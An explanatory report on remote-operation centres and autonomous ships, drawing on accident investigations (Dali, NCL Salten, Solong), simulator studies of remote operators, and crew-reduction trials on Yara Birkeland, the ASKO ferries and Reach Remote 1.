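The second blackout had a different cause. The crew had been feeding fuel to the two running generators with a flushing pump, which is meant for cleaning the pipes. Unlike the proper fuel pumps, it did not restart automatically after the first blackout, so the generators ran short of fuel.

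| Minutes and seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:09 | First blackout, with the bow about 975 metres from the bridge |
| 4:01 | The main engine stops |
| 3:11 | An electrician restores power by closing two breakers by hand |
| 3:10 | The senior pilot phones the pilots' dispatcher and asks for the bridge to be closed |
| 2:31 | The pilot calls for a tug |
| 2:25 | The dispatcher phones the bridge authority |
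| 2:07 | The pilot orders the crew to drop the port anchor |
| 2:05 | Second blackout |
| 1:33 | The electrician restores power again |
| 1:16 | The authority's duty officer tells police at the bridge to stop traffic |
| 0:48 | Police have blocked both ends |
| 0:27 | The bosun, a senior deck rating, reports that he has released the anchor |
| 0:00 | The bow strikes a pier at 6.4 knots |

The people on board could do very little to change the ship's path. The electrician's first repair brought back the steering pumps, but a rudder has much less effect when the propeller is not pushing water past it. The nearest tug needed 16 minutes to reach the ship. The bow thruster, a sideways propeller for slow manoeuvres, had no power and would not have worked at that speed. Even releasing the anchor immediately would probably have been too late. The NTSB found that the crew and pilots acted promptly,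 but that the loss of propulsion so close to the bridge made their actions ineffective.

The seven-second phone call achieved far more, as no traffic was crossing the bridge when it fell. Seven road workers and an inspector were still on it because nobody had warned them, and six of the workers died. According to the NTSB, they might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up if somebody had warned them when the police received their order.

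A pilot ashore could have made the same call if they knew the harbour and whom to ring. A ROC with a direct line to the police might have been quicker, since the message passed through two other people and took 2 minutes 22 seconds to stop the traffic. But the operator would first have had to notice the blackout, and their screen might have gone blank too. *Dali*'s data recorder stopped receiving speed, steering and position data within three seconds, and the emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although the rules allow only 45. An unmanned ship would need batteries to keep its cameras and data link running during a blackout.

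The ship's breakers could have done the electrician's first job faster, but the crew had set them to manual, which no rule or company guidance forbade. In automatic mode, they would have restored low-voltage power in ten seconds instead of 58. The engineers would then have had more time to recover the engine, although both blackouts would still have happened.

Navigation software would not have prevented the start of the accident, because *Dali* was on a sensible course when the wire came loose. Better inspection was a more promising remedy, since the NTSB thinks a heat-sensing camera might have revealed the bad connection. There had also been a warning about the flushing pump, which caused a blackout in port the day before. A crewless ship would need fuel pumps that restart themselves, because nobody could run down several decks to restart them, as *Dali*'s third engineer did.

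### *NCL Salten*: asleep with the alarm off

A bridge navigational watch alarm is designed to deal with a watchkeeper who falls asleep. The officer must press a button, or show some other sign of activity, at an interval that the master can set between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer does not, a light flashes, then a buzzer sounds on the bridge, and then an alarm wakes the master or another officer. International rules require the device on most cargo ships, but not on the smallest. *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015), by NSIA's predecessor, AIBN, recommended that Norway close this gap after a skipper on a small vessel fell asleep and ran aground.

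At 135 metres long, *NCL Salten* was large enough to have the alarm. It had 16 people on board when it sailed from Averøy for the Trondheim fjord in May 2025. The second officer took over the watch from the captain around midnight and at some point fell asleep. He was the only person on the bridge, and the ship missed its turn into the fjord, according to a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB quoted by CBS News (2025). At 05:06 on 22 May it ran ashore at about 16 knots. It stopped seven metres from a house, as Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*.

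Inspectors found that the alarm was off. Prosecutors charged the captain with switching it off and taking the key to his cabin, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kaptein og navigatør tiltalt etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. But in court he said he had never switched it on because a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him, and that he forgot it again while handing over the watch. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that he received a 30-day suspended sentence in the summer of 2026. The second officer admits falling asleep but, as of July, denied criminal negligence, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026).

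It is less certain that the alarm would have saved the ship. Norway's maritime authority believes it could have, according to Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off*. The captain's lawyer argued that the ship was going so fast that it might have grounded anyway, Teknisk Ukeblad reports in *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. At 16 knots a ship covers 0.8 nautical miles in three minutes and 3.2 in twelve, so the outcome would have depended on the alarm's setting and on when the officer fell asleep. According to a post in the seafarers' forum discussion *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, the look-out's watch ended at 04:20. A forum post is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the officer was alone for 46 minutes and could have slept through several alarm intervals.

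It also matters why the officer was tired, because watchkeepers will keep getting tired if a ship has too few of them. Schuler reported in 2025 that the authorities were looking at manning and hours of rest. The charges concern the alarm and the officer's sleep, so the convictions and denials in court do not settle whether the ship had enough crew.

MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's marine investigators, describes another ship with its watch alarm off and makes recommendations on fatigue and manning to the company and the flag state. Davies (2026), in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, summarises an official Bahamian report on the ferry *Commodore Goodwill*, which hit a fishing boat in 2022 in a collision that killed three people. The ferry's shift pattern left the crew short of sleep, and they routinely failed to use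 look-outs properly.

A remote operator who was awake could easily have responded to *NCL Salten*'s missed turn. It would have shown on a chart display, and the operator could have called the bridge or, with the right controls, turned the ship. Someone ashore could also have checked at departure that the watch alarm was on. But remote operators also work nights, so a ROC needs its own safeguards against operators falling asleep.

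Software alone would probably have avoided the grounding. Many ships already have autopilots that can follow a planned route and turn at each waypoint, and a simple program could call the captain when the ship leaves that route. Such a system would still have to be hard to switch off by mistake.

### *Solong* and *Stena Immaculate*: eight hours on one heading

The tanker *Stena Immaculate* was anchored off the Humber estuary in England on 10 March 2025, carrying about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel. *Solong*, a container ship on a regular North Sea route, had left Grangemouth in Scotland at 20:00 the evening before. According to gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*, its master kept the watch until about 23:00. Around 01:30, *Solong* turned onto a heading of about 150 degrees and kept it for more than eight hours, apart from a slight deviation at 03:45.

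*Solong*'s master returned to the bridge at 07:00 and kept watch alone, according to the *Solong Stena Immaculate Interim Report* (2025) from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). At 09:47 *Solong* hit the side of the tanker *Stena Immaculate* at about 16 knots, and fires broke out on both ships. Rescuers brought 36 of the 37 crew members ashore, according to Cedre's *MV Stena Immaculate*, and one person died.

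Visibility varied between a quarter of a mile and two miles, so an officer relying on sight alone would have had between one minute and seven and a half minutes to see the tanker and turn. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* points out that neither ship had a dedicated look-out, although the rules require one in fog. The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that the watch requirements are different for a ship at anchor. A look-out on the tanker might have warned people to get away from the side, but an anchored tanker cannot move out of the way in a few minutes.

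These initial findings, which MAIB published on 3 April 2025, do not explain why *Solong* did not turn. British prosecutors charged the ship's master. *Regulations versus reality*, a column in Baird Maritime, predicted that the criminal case might delay the final report.

What would have helped depends on the explanation. A watch alarm can wake a sleeping officer or reveal an empty bridge, but an officer busy with paperwork can press the button every few minutes and still not look outside. Radar and AIS can trigger an alarm about a specific vessel ahead, but Eriksen found that crews often ignore or switch off such alarms in confined waters. MAIB has noticed the same reluctance to use them, according to Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*.

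This is about the simplest encounter collision avoidance software can face. The tanker was not moving, so the time to impact was the distance divided by *Solong*'s own speed. At six miles, the software would have had more than 22 minutes to make a small turn. In simulated tests by Krasowski and colleagues, every collision involved another ship that broke the rules, which an anchored tanker is unlikely to do. The software would help only if it was left on and had a working radar or a good AIS signal.

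A remote operator would have had the same information on a screen. But moving the watchkeeper ashore probably would not have solved the problem, because the job would still have been to watch a ship hold its course for hours. In its annual report, MAIB said that "humans do not make good monitors" and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reports, called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role. This is a good argument for giving software the routine look-out, but a weaker one for a ROC in which one person passively watches several ships.

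### *Ingun*: a boat that carried on alone

NSIA's *Report on marine accident with fall over board* (2026) describes what happened to an ordinary boat after it lost its only crew member. On 20 February 2025, a fisherman was setting crab pots from *Ingun* in a fjord in northern Norway when he fell overboard. The boat kept its course and speed for almost two hours, then ran aground and sank. The sinking set off its emergency beacon, which gave rescuers their first alert. They found the man dead near his last string of pots, just over four hours after he fell. The report does not establish with certainty how he went overboard.

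*Ingun* was not an autonomous vessel and had no fallback state for sailing without a person, so it kept going until it grounded. Nobody was aboard to be hurt, but it might have hit another boat in the fjord.

A remote operator watching a deck camera could have stopped the engine and called for help almost two hours earlier. A transmitter on the fisherman's clothing would have been much cheaper and could have cut the engine when he went overboard. Either might have left him close enough to the boat to climb back, if he was still able to. He would have had little time in northern Norwegian waters in February, so an earlier alarm might not have saved him. It is not clear that either measure would have prevented the fall, and software could have done so only by taking over the work with the pots.

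### Cases chosen by their outcome

Investigators open a case when something goes badly wrong or nearly does. If *Viking Sky*'s engineers had added oil after the first alarm, the ship would have reached Stavanger and nobody would have written a report. Nor did anyone write reports about the officers on other ships who stayed awake the night *NCL Salten* grounded. The reports show that crews sometimes save ships and sometimes fail them, but not how often either happens.

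Four low-oil alarms from one generator are easier to notice in a timeline of *Viking Sky*'s morning than they were at the time. The engineers saw them among roughly 200 alarms in eight hours. Of these, 88 were tank warnings that appeared and cleared within two minutes, probably because of a brief sensor fault. Each oil alarm also cleared itself within a minute. NSIA still thinks that any engineer should respond to such an alarm by adding oil, and that seems fair, but a remote operator looking at the same screen could easily have made the same mistake.

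The rescue was also less clear a success than it looks. The engineers regained enough propulsion with less than two minutes to spare, after losing time on restarts that could not work until they added oil. If they had needed three more minutes, investigators would probably have judged the same actions too slow. Investigators could not fully explain the delay, partly because nobody had recorded the sound in the engine control room. On *Dali*, the recorder also did not capture the engine room's side of its phone calls with the bridge. Investigators therefore find it harder to establish what engineers knew, and when, than what happened on the bridge, although engineers' work is some of the hardest to move ashore.

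Luck is also easy to mistake for skill. The *Dali*'s pilot was right to call for the bridge to be closed, but police stopped the traffic so quickly because they were already at both ends of the bridge for the roadworks. On a night without roadworks, the same call might have reached the authority in time, but with nobody close enough to stop the cars.

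## Simulator experiments with remote operators

In a simulator, researchers can seat a qualified officer at a remote operator's screens, make something go wrong on the simulated ship and record what the officer does. They can't rerun a real accident, such as *Viking Sky*'s blackout, to see what would have happened with the engineers in an office ashore.

Most of the experiments recreate the moment when a ship that has operated autonomously for hours meets something it can't handle. An operator ashore then has to work out from screens where the ship is, what has gone wrong and how long there is to act. A master called to the bridge has at least been aboard in the same weather all day, while a remote operator may have spent the past hour watching a different ship in a different sea.

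### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must still handle the hardest moments of the job, but no longer gets the daily practice that used to prepare people for them.

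Manual control skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few actions and the process settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. A remote operator who is out of practice might give too much rudder, then too much the other way, and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the ship or their own steering.

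Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. The same could happen in shipping, since the first remote operators are likely to be former ships' officers.

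An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once has very little of that picture.

Operators can't reliably catch problems by watching screens all day. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. An autopilot might hold a straight course by applying more and more rudder as a fault worsens, and the operator would see nothing odd until the rudder reached its limit.

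Her remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their work gives them the least practice. The classification society DNV already has a standard for the competences of remote operators, described in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025). However, an operator who meets the standard can be out of practice a few months later.

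*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, and ships differ from industrial plants. Bainbridge accepted that a person can step in if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A ship can often be left that long in mid-ocean, but not in a harbour entrance.

### MUNIN's shore control centre

MUNIN, an EU project that ran from 2012 to 2015, was an early attempt to test the idea on ships. Its researchers designed a bulk carrier that would cross the ocean without a crew and take one on board near port. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes the project's control centre and its trials.

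Each operator watched six ships from a workstation with six displays. Six nautical officers had helped identify 145 items of information, which the designers arranged in nine groups for each ship. A green flag meant a group was normal, yellow meant it needed attention, and red meant the situation was critical. The operator could deal with a red flag alone or ask a supervisor to bring in a captain or an engineer. The operator and captain moved to a separate room for precise manoeuvring.

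The researchers ran two sets of trials in Warnemünde, Germany, and a third at Chalmers, between September 2014 and May 2015. They stated in advance what they expected operators to manage.

| What operators had to do | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|
| Send the boarding crew off and start autonomous sailing | Expectation not rejected |
| Take direct control in time for a sudden evasive manoeuvre, for example with a target 4 nautical miles away | Not rejected |
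| Deal with an engine malfunction and change the voyage plan | Not rejected |
| Prepare the ship for a crew to board | Not rejected |
| Handle two events at once while watching six ships | Inconclusive |
| Manoeuvre the ship precisely by remote control | Rejected |

A result of "not rejected" is weaker than a pass, because the researchers relied on scenarios, questionnaires and interviews and did not run the same events on a crewed bridge for comparison. The inconclusive result matters most to an owner who wants one operator to replace several watchkeepers. Participants in that test prioritised competing alarms sensibly, but the parallel events took more of their attention, and the researchers had analysed too little of the data to reach a conclusion.

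Remote manoeuvring failed mainly because the operators had too little time to learn how the ship handled and because the support software had limited functions. The simulated ship also responded to steering with a delay of about two seconds. More practice might be enough for an operator to learn how one ship handles, but an operator who looks after six different ships would have to learn this for each of them.

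### What the operators missed

In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) looked more closely at a two-day session with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. Each had about an hour of individual instruction and practice. They then took turns as operator, captain and engineer in five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, another ship that broke the collision rules, and an approach to port followed by a crew change.

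Video showed one operator missing an alarm while absorbed in several other tasks. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it". Other alarms came too late for operators to react comfortably. A late alarm may do little harm on a bridge, where an officer has usually been following the situation before it sounds, but the operators ashore often first learned of a situation from the alarm. The researchers concluded that alarm limits copied from a ship may not suit a control centre, and that alarms should show which way a problem is developing.

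Some of the delay came from how the team worked. The centre had no rule about when to call for help. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the other ship himself and later admitted calling the captain late. The captain then had to make the final decision knowing less about the situation than the operator.

The participants complained that they could not feel the waves or hear the engines, and they wanted cameras and microphones to check what the screens showed. Students at Chalmers had predicted this loss of bodily cues. But no participant felt the ship's motion, so the trials can't show how much better they would have done with it. Some of the software was also unfinished, which caused separate problems.

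The later study *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018) partly answered the objection about software by giving six participants a remote control prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. It still found slow decisions, a tendency to rely too much on the automation, and the loss of ship sense. With five people in one study and six in the other, the trials are useful for identifying ways a control centre can go wrong, but they can't show how often each would happen.

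### How long a takeover takes

Remote operators' unsafe control actions seem to be concentrated in handovers of control and emergencies, according to a review of 100 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) have tested operators in both situations, with more participants than MUNIN had.

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, put each of 32 participants through two critical events. The software detected one event and handed over control, while the participant had to notice the other and step in. The researchers varied five conditions at random.

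| Condition | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but performance only slightly |
| Ships to supervise | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

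Gamers did as well as navigators, probably because a short intervention on a screen rewards quick reading of a display, which gamers practise constantly. Such a task gives little scope for a navigator's knowledge of how a pilot station or a fishing fleet affects traffic, so the experiment doesn't show that a gamer could run a ship for a month. It also had only 32 participants for 32 combinations of conditions (five conditions with two settings each), so it could easily miss a moderate difference that depended on a particular combination.

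The weak effect of monitoring time is encouraging, but 30 minutes is only about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, and a watch lasts several hours. Twenty seconds is very short for a large ship, since a loaded bulk carrier would barely have started to turn. The shorter limit is probably more relevant to designers of small harbour ferries.

For large ships, masters who take over from their own officers are a useful comparison. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (September 2025), reports a survey of 47 masters. They estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide, though a few needed as long as 10 minutes. Experience made no difference to the estimates.

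In the crossing used earlier, a collision is 14 minutes away when the ships are 4 miles apart. A three-minute takeover would leave 11 minutes, which is plenty. If the software alerts the operator only when the ships are 2 miles apart, seven minutes remain and the same takeover leaves four. A designer can improve safety more here by making the alert earlier than by cutting a few seconds from the operator's response.

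The masters gave these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator at a console doesn't have to make. Of the 37 masters, 27 said that the officer on watch had handed over effectively in their most stressful emergency, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms and messages. The operator of an unmanned ship has no officer on board and must rely on the alarms and messages. The masters mentioned fire as a reason for being called only when the researchers asked about their most stressful experience, so a designer who asks seafarers only about typical emergencies may get an incomplete list.

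### Showing what the software intends

Software might give operators more explanation than alarms do. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can't check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Even that requires the computer to work in a way the operator can follow. Researchers call a display transparent if it is designed to help the operator do this. In the crossing example, it might show the planned turn to starboard, the rule that requires it and the radar data behind the decision.

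Koen van de Merwe has studied such displays most thoroughly. For his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they use to avoid collisions, and developed the displays with five navigators. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes a later test of the displays with 34 navigators. They had to interpret what an autonomous collision avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations, half simple and half complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data.

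More transparency improved situational awareness without adding to mental workload. It also cancelled the effect of complex traffic on comprehension, the second level of situational awareness. But navigators took longer to understand the decision and the planned action when the display also showed the reasoning. The researchers warn developers to be careful with such displays when time is short. An operator with 20 seconds probably needs only the planned track, though one with ten minutes has time to read why the ship is turning.

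Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, obtained a less favourable result with nautical students and licensed navigators. They used a standard awareness test that compares participants' answers about the situation with what was really happening. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen, but the layers did not raise all three levels of awareness uniformly. Participants also tended towards passive decisions. A clear picture of the software's plan may falsely reassure people when the plan is wrong.

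A single number showing how confident a system is appears to be a poor substitute for an explanation. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) tested a collision avoidance aid that was highly reliable but sometimes wrong. They hoped that showing a confidence measure beside some of its recommendations would help people judge when to follow it but, as the title indicates, it did not. The task was simplified, so a better-designed measure on a real bridge display might still help.

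An engine room experiment gives designers a reason to be cautious about hiding readings that seem unimportant to save reading time. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) tested 16 marine engineers with two displays. One showed every reading, grouped by what it meant for the engine. The other showed only the readings that engineers had rated most important and put the rest behind a click. Each fault in the test changed at least one reading visible on both displays.

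With the full display, the engineers noticed a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter faster and identified both faults more often. The displays made no significant difference for two kinds of leak. The researchers still consider a short list of critical readings promising, provided that accessing the other readings doesn't take too much attention. Their full display covered one engine room, and six such displays side by side might well overwhelm the operator.

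### Sound, a wider view and motion

MUNIN's participants had asked for cameras and microphones, and newer workstations provide them. NTNU's Prometheus workstation has a panoramic picture, sound that comes from the direction of its source, and feedback through several senses. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, these features and simpler controls substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental load. The organisation, which promotes this technology, reports only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much the sound contributed or whether a good picture alone would have worked nearly as well.

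The reasons for using sound apply to more than one workstation. An operator who is looking at another screen can still hear an alarm, and the operators in *From desk to field* missed or nearly missed silent ones. They might similarly notice from the sound of an engine that something has changed before they know what.

The case for motion is weaker. Man and colleagues suggested vibrating equipment in their 2015 study but didn't test it. Simulated motion would also be awkward to use when one operator watches several ships, since a chair can reproduce the rolling of only one at a time. An operator who has taken control of a single ship in waves could benefit more. To find out, researchers would need to have the same operators perform the same manoeuvres with and without motion, and count the errors.

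### One operator and several ships

Owners save little if every ship still needs its own watchkeeper ashore. MUNIN planned for six ships per operator, and Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports a Norwegian trial in which one centre supervised three ships. A rough calculation shows how quickly requests for help begin to overlap.

Suppose each ship needs help once in four hours on average, for 10 minutes each time. Ten minutes is 1/24 of four hours, so the chance that any one of the other ships makes no request during an intervention is e^(−1/24), or 95.9 per cent. With three ships, there are two others. The chance that both stay quiet is 0.959 × 0.959, or 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that a new request arrives while the operator is busy. For n ships the chance is

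P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1)/24)

With 10 ships, the chance that a new request arrives while the operator is handling another is 31 per cent. The operator would handle about 20 requests in an eight-hour shift, and a new one would arrive during roughly six of them.

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the ships' problems are independent, meaning that a problem on one ship makes a problem on another no more likely. They are not independent in a storm, which can cause problems on several ships at once. Suppose all the ships are in bad weather 5 per cent of the time, and half of their requests for help come then. Each ship still generates one request every four hours on average, but during the storm it generates one every 24 minutes.

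| Ships per operator | Average workload, as a share of the operator's time | Overlap if troubles are independent | Overlap with shared storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 8% | 30% |
| 6 | 25% | 19% | 49% |
| 10 | 42% | 31% | 58% |

The average workload looks comfortable in every row, but during the storm even three ships produce 75 minutes of work per hour, so one operator falls behind. The storm figures are invented, but any problem that affects several ships at once has a similar effect. A faulty software update or a broken data link could affect the whole fleet in good weather.

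An overlap isn't always dangerous. A yellow flag about a fuel pump can wait 10 minutes, and a ship in a safe fallback state can wait longer, although holding position may be hardest in the storm that caused the queue. MUNIN's supervisor could share the work among other people, but they would also have to be paid on quiet days. A manager could also give each operator ships in different seas, so that one storm doesn't affect them all, but the operator would then have to know several coasts and their customs.

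The calculation is also optimistic because it counts only the minutes spent helping a ship, and leaves no time for the operator to understand the next one. In the NTNU experiment, performance fell when people supervised three ships instead of one. An operator who divided an hour equally among six ships would look at each for 10 minutes, less than the 15 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves to get the feel of one process.

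### Real boredom, real fear and months of routine

Participants in an experiment expect something to happen, and it usually does. The marine engineers faced two faults in each run of nine and a half minutes. By contrast, an operator watching one ship that needs help every four hours on average has only about a 12 per cent chance of receiving any request in a given half-hour, and most requests would be minor. A 30-minute laboratory session can't reproduce the boredom of someone who has watched uneventful crossings for months.

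Habits also change over longer periods of routine work, as they did when *Viking Sky*'s engineers lowered their alarm limits. A participant with an hour's practice hasn't had time to learn which alarms usually mean nothing, or to find a way of silencing them. These experiments also haven't followed the same operators for months to see how fast their ship handling declined. Short trials can exaggerate problems too, since operators who know their equipment well would presumably fumble less than MUNIN's beginners did.

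Simulators also leave out fear, but this omission is more complicated. An officer on a burning ship may die, and no simulator comes close to reproducing that danger. A remote operator is physically safe both in a simulator and at work, so a simulator reproduces the operator's physical situation fairly well. It doesn't reproduce the knowledge that a wrong turn could kill the crew of a fishing boat or lead to prosecution. That pressure could make some people concentrate and others freeze.

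Researchers can make the trials more realistic. The Dutch institute MARIN linked several simulators, including a moving platform for a fast boat, so that 12 naval professionals could run a frigate accompanied by four uncrewed vessels. The experiment lasted only two days. Christensen and colleagues had five people override a real vessel in Trondheim harbour while describing their thoughts aloud. Using a real vessel adds some of the pressure that simulators lack, but the participants knew they were in a trial and so were still expecting an alarm.

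Unannounced drills during ordinary shifts would come closer to real conditions. A centre could show a false fault on an operator's screen at four in the morning, several months after the last real one, and time the response. Such drills would have to be rare. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if somebody artificially makes it fail more often, and an operator who suspects a drill may respond slowly to a real fire.

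## Ships in service with fewer people or none

Ships in ordinary service go through months of routine that simulator trials leave out. By 2026, small survey vessels were working far offshore with nobody aboard, but the best-known autonomous cargo ships and ferries still carried people, even those with software that could steer them from quay to quay.

### *Yara Birkeland*

In 2017 Yara, a Norwegian fertiliser company, and the technology group Kongsberg began developing a battery-powered container ship that would sail without a crew. A conventional crew would run it at first and leave once the technology and the law were ready, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara har taget levering af Yara Birkeland*.

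*Yara Birkeland* entered commercial service in spring 2022. It carries up to 120 containers from Yara's factory at Herøya to the deep-sea port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles away, in about an hour. In a 2024 review, after 175 voyages, Yara reported that the ship had made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. By the time of the review, it could leave the quay, cross and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched.

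The ship still had a crew of three. Somebody had to moor it by hand, because engineers were still testing the robotic mooring arms. Tests had not yet begun on the AI system that was supposed to decide how to respond to other ships, obstacles and weather.

The target date for sailing the Yara Birkeland without a crew was repeatedly pushed back. According to the trade publication Ship Technology, Kongsberg and other companies set a goal in 2018 of remote operation by 2019 and full autonomy by 2020. In 2021 Kongsberg announced a two-year test that would end with the ship's certification as autonomous. *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*, in Maritime Danmark, reports that about 18 months after the ship entered service, its project manager hoped to reach that point within another two years. In 2024 Yara expected the trial to be nearly complete by early 2026. In February 2026 the ship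 still had a bridge team aboard.

In its review, Yara attributes the crew of three to "regulatory issues", but Knut Midtsian, who works on the project, said that robust technical solutions had also taken longer than expected. The two delays are connected, because a company has to build a system and document its reliability before an authority can approve it. In 2024 nobody had tested the system meant to replace the look-out, so a regulator would have had no basis for approving an empty bridge even if the rules had been ready. The missing rules probably added to the delay, since Yara couldn't know how much evidence would be enough.

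Cost doesn't explain why the crew stayed, because removing them would help the ship pay for itself sooner. Another member of the project team said the ship saves money on every container but will take a very long time to pay for itself. He thought the publicity made up for the long wait, but the owner of the tenth such ship couldn't expect as much.

### The chief engineer goes ashore

Two electric cargo ferries followed, *Marit* and *Therese*, which belong to the Norwegian grocery company ASKO and cross the Oslofjord between Horten and Moss. Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs a ROC in Horten that serves both ferries and *Yara Birkeland*.

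Massterly's recent approvals are for a project called Chief-to-Shore, which moves only the chief engineer's job ashore. They do not permit navigation from shore. Kongsberg Maritime describes an engineer at a desk who monitors and controls the power system, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships. The master and navigator stay aboard during the tests and keep in touch by radio and video.

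| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | DNV approves the concept in principle; Kongsberg Maritime expects full approval the same year |
| July 2025 | Massterly gets approval to do the job from shore for one ship |
| October 2025 | One operator may look after two ships |
| February 2026 | Massterly completes internal testing and starts a trial with three ships |

In June 2026, the Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's programme for *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), a talk by Massterly's managers, still listed the three-ship trial as the latest step.

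On the first shift with three ships, a technician in Horten worked with the bridge teams on all of them. He told Workboat365 that good tools helped, but that talking with the crew made it work. If a reading looked odd, he could ask somebody on the ship to check. The trial is therefore fairly weak evidence of how he would manage with nobody aboard.

To help operators manage divided attention, the control centre's displays show all three ships together until one needs help, then give that ship more of the screen. Krogness, describing the related research project SEAMLESS, says that if several ships have trouble at once, another remote crew takes responsibility for some of them. This would resolve overlapping requests, provided a second crew is on duty and not already busy with its own ships.

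Ship Technology reported in 2024 that the ASKO ferries' crews had shrunk from six to three in about a year and a half, and would fall to two once the engineer moved ashore. *Marit* still had two people aboard in July 2026. Krogness says that the ferry was awaiting final approval and that the crew could take control if necessary. Kongsberg plans to move the navigator ashore next and the master last.

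The savings depend on how many ships each person ashore can handle. Three ships with three crew each have nine people on duty. With one engineer ashore for all three ships, the number falls to seven. If one navigator and one master ashore could also cover all three, it would fall to three. If each ship needed its own navigator and master in Horten, it would stay at seven, and the owner would also have to pay for the control room.

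The order in which the crew were removed is surprising, because engineers were the last to leave in Kooij's cost model. But she modelled a short-sea container ship with a conventional engine room, whereas these three ships run on batteries and make short voyages. Supervision has moved off the ships permanently, but Kongsberg says that engineers travel from the control centre to fix faults on board.

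Such short voyages also make a breakdown less dangerous. In the earlier example of two pumps and no engineer, the chance of losing both on a 14-day voyage was 98λ², where λ is the daily chance that one fails. A ship could make 336 one-hour crossings in the same two weeks, and if somebody repaired any fault between crossings, the total chance of losing both pumps would be about 0.3λ², or 1/336 of the chance on the ocean voyage. Shared faults, such as a blocked water inlet, would narrow this gap. A drifting fjord ferry is also much closer to a tug than a ship in mid-ocean.

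### *Reach Remote 1*

The survey vessel *Reach Remote 1* carries an underwater robot for inspecting pipelines and the seabed. The Norwegian company Reach Subsea has run it offshore without anyone aboard since 2025.

The company moved people away from the vessel in stages. During sea trials, operators controlled it from a temporary centre on a nearby support vessel, Kongsberg Maritime reports. When commercial work began in April 2025, a support vessel still accompanied it so that people could watch it directly. On 11 October it left for the Ormen Lange gas field alone, according to Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025). It received full Norwegian certification in February 2026, as the company announced in *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). In May the British authorities accepted that certification for work in UK waters.

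This history weakens the argument that regulators alone kept the crews on the Norwegian cargo ships. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which also oversees *Yara Birkeland* and *Marit*, certified *Reach Remote 1* within a year of its first commercial job, after a slow and demanding approval process. In *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026), the company's vice president for the project said it had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control as on a crewed vessel. She called the removal of the support vessel "a hard-fought victory".

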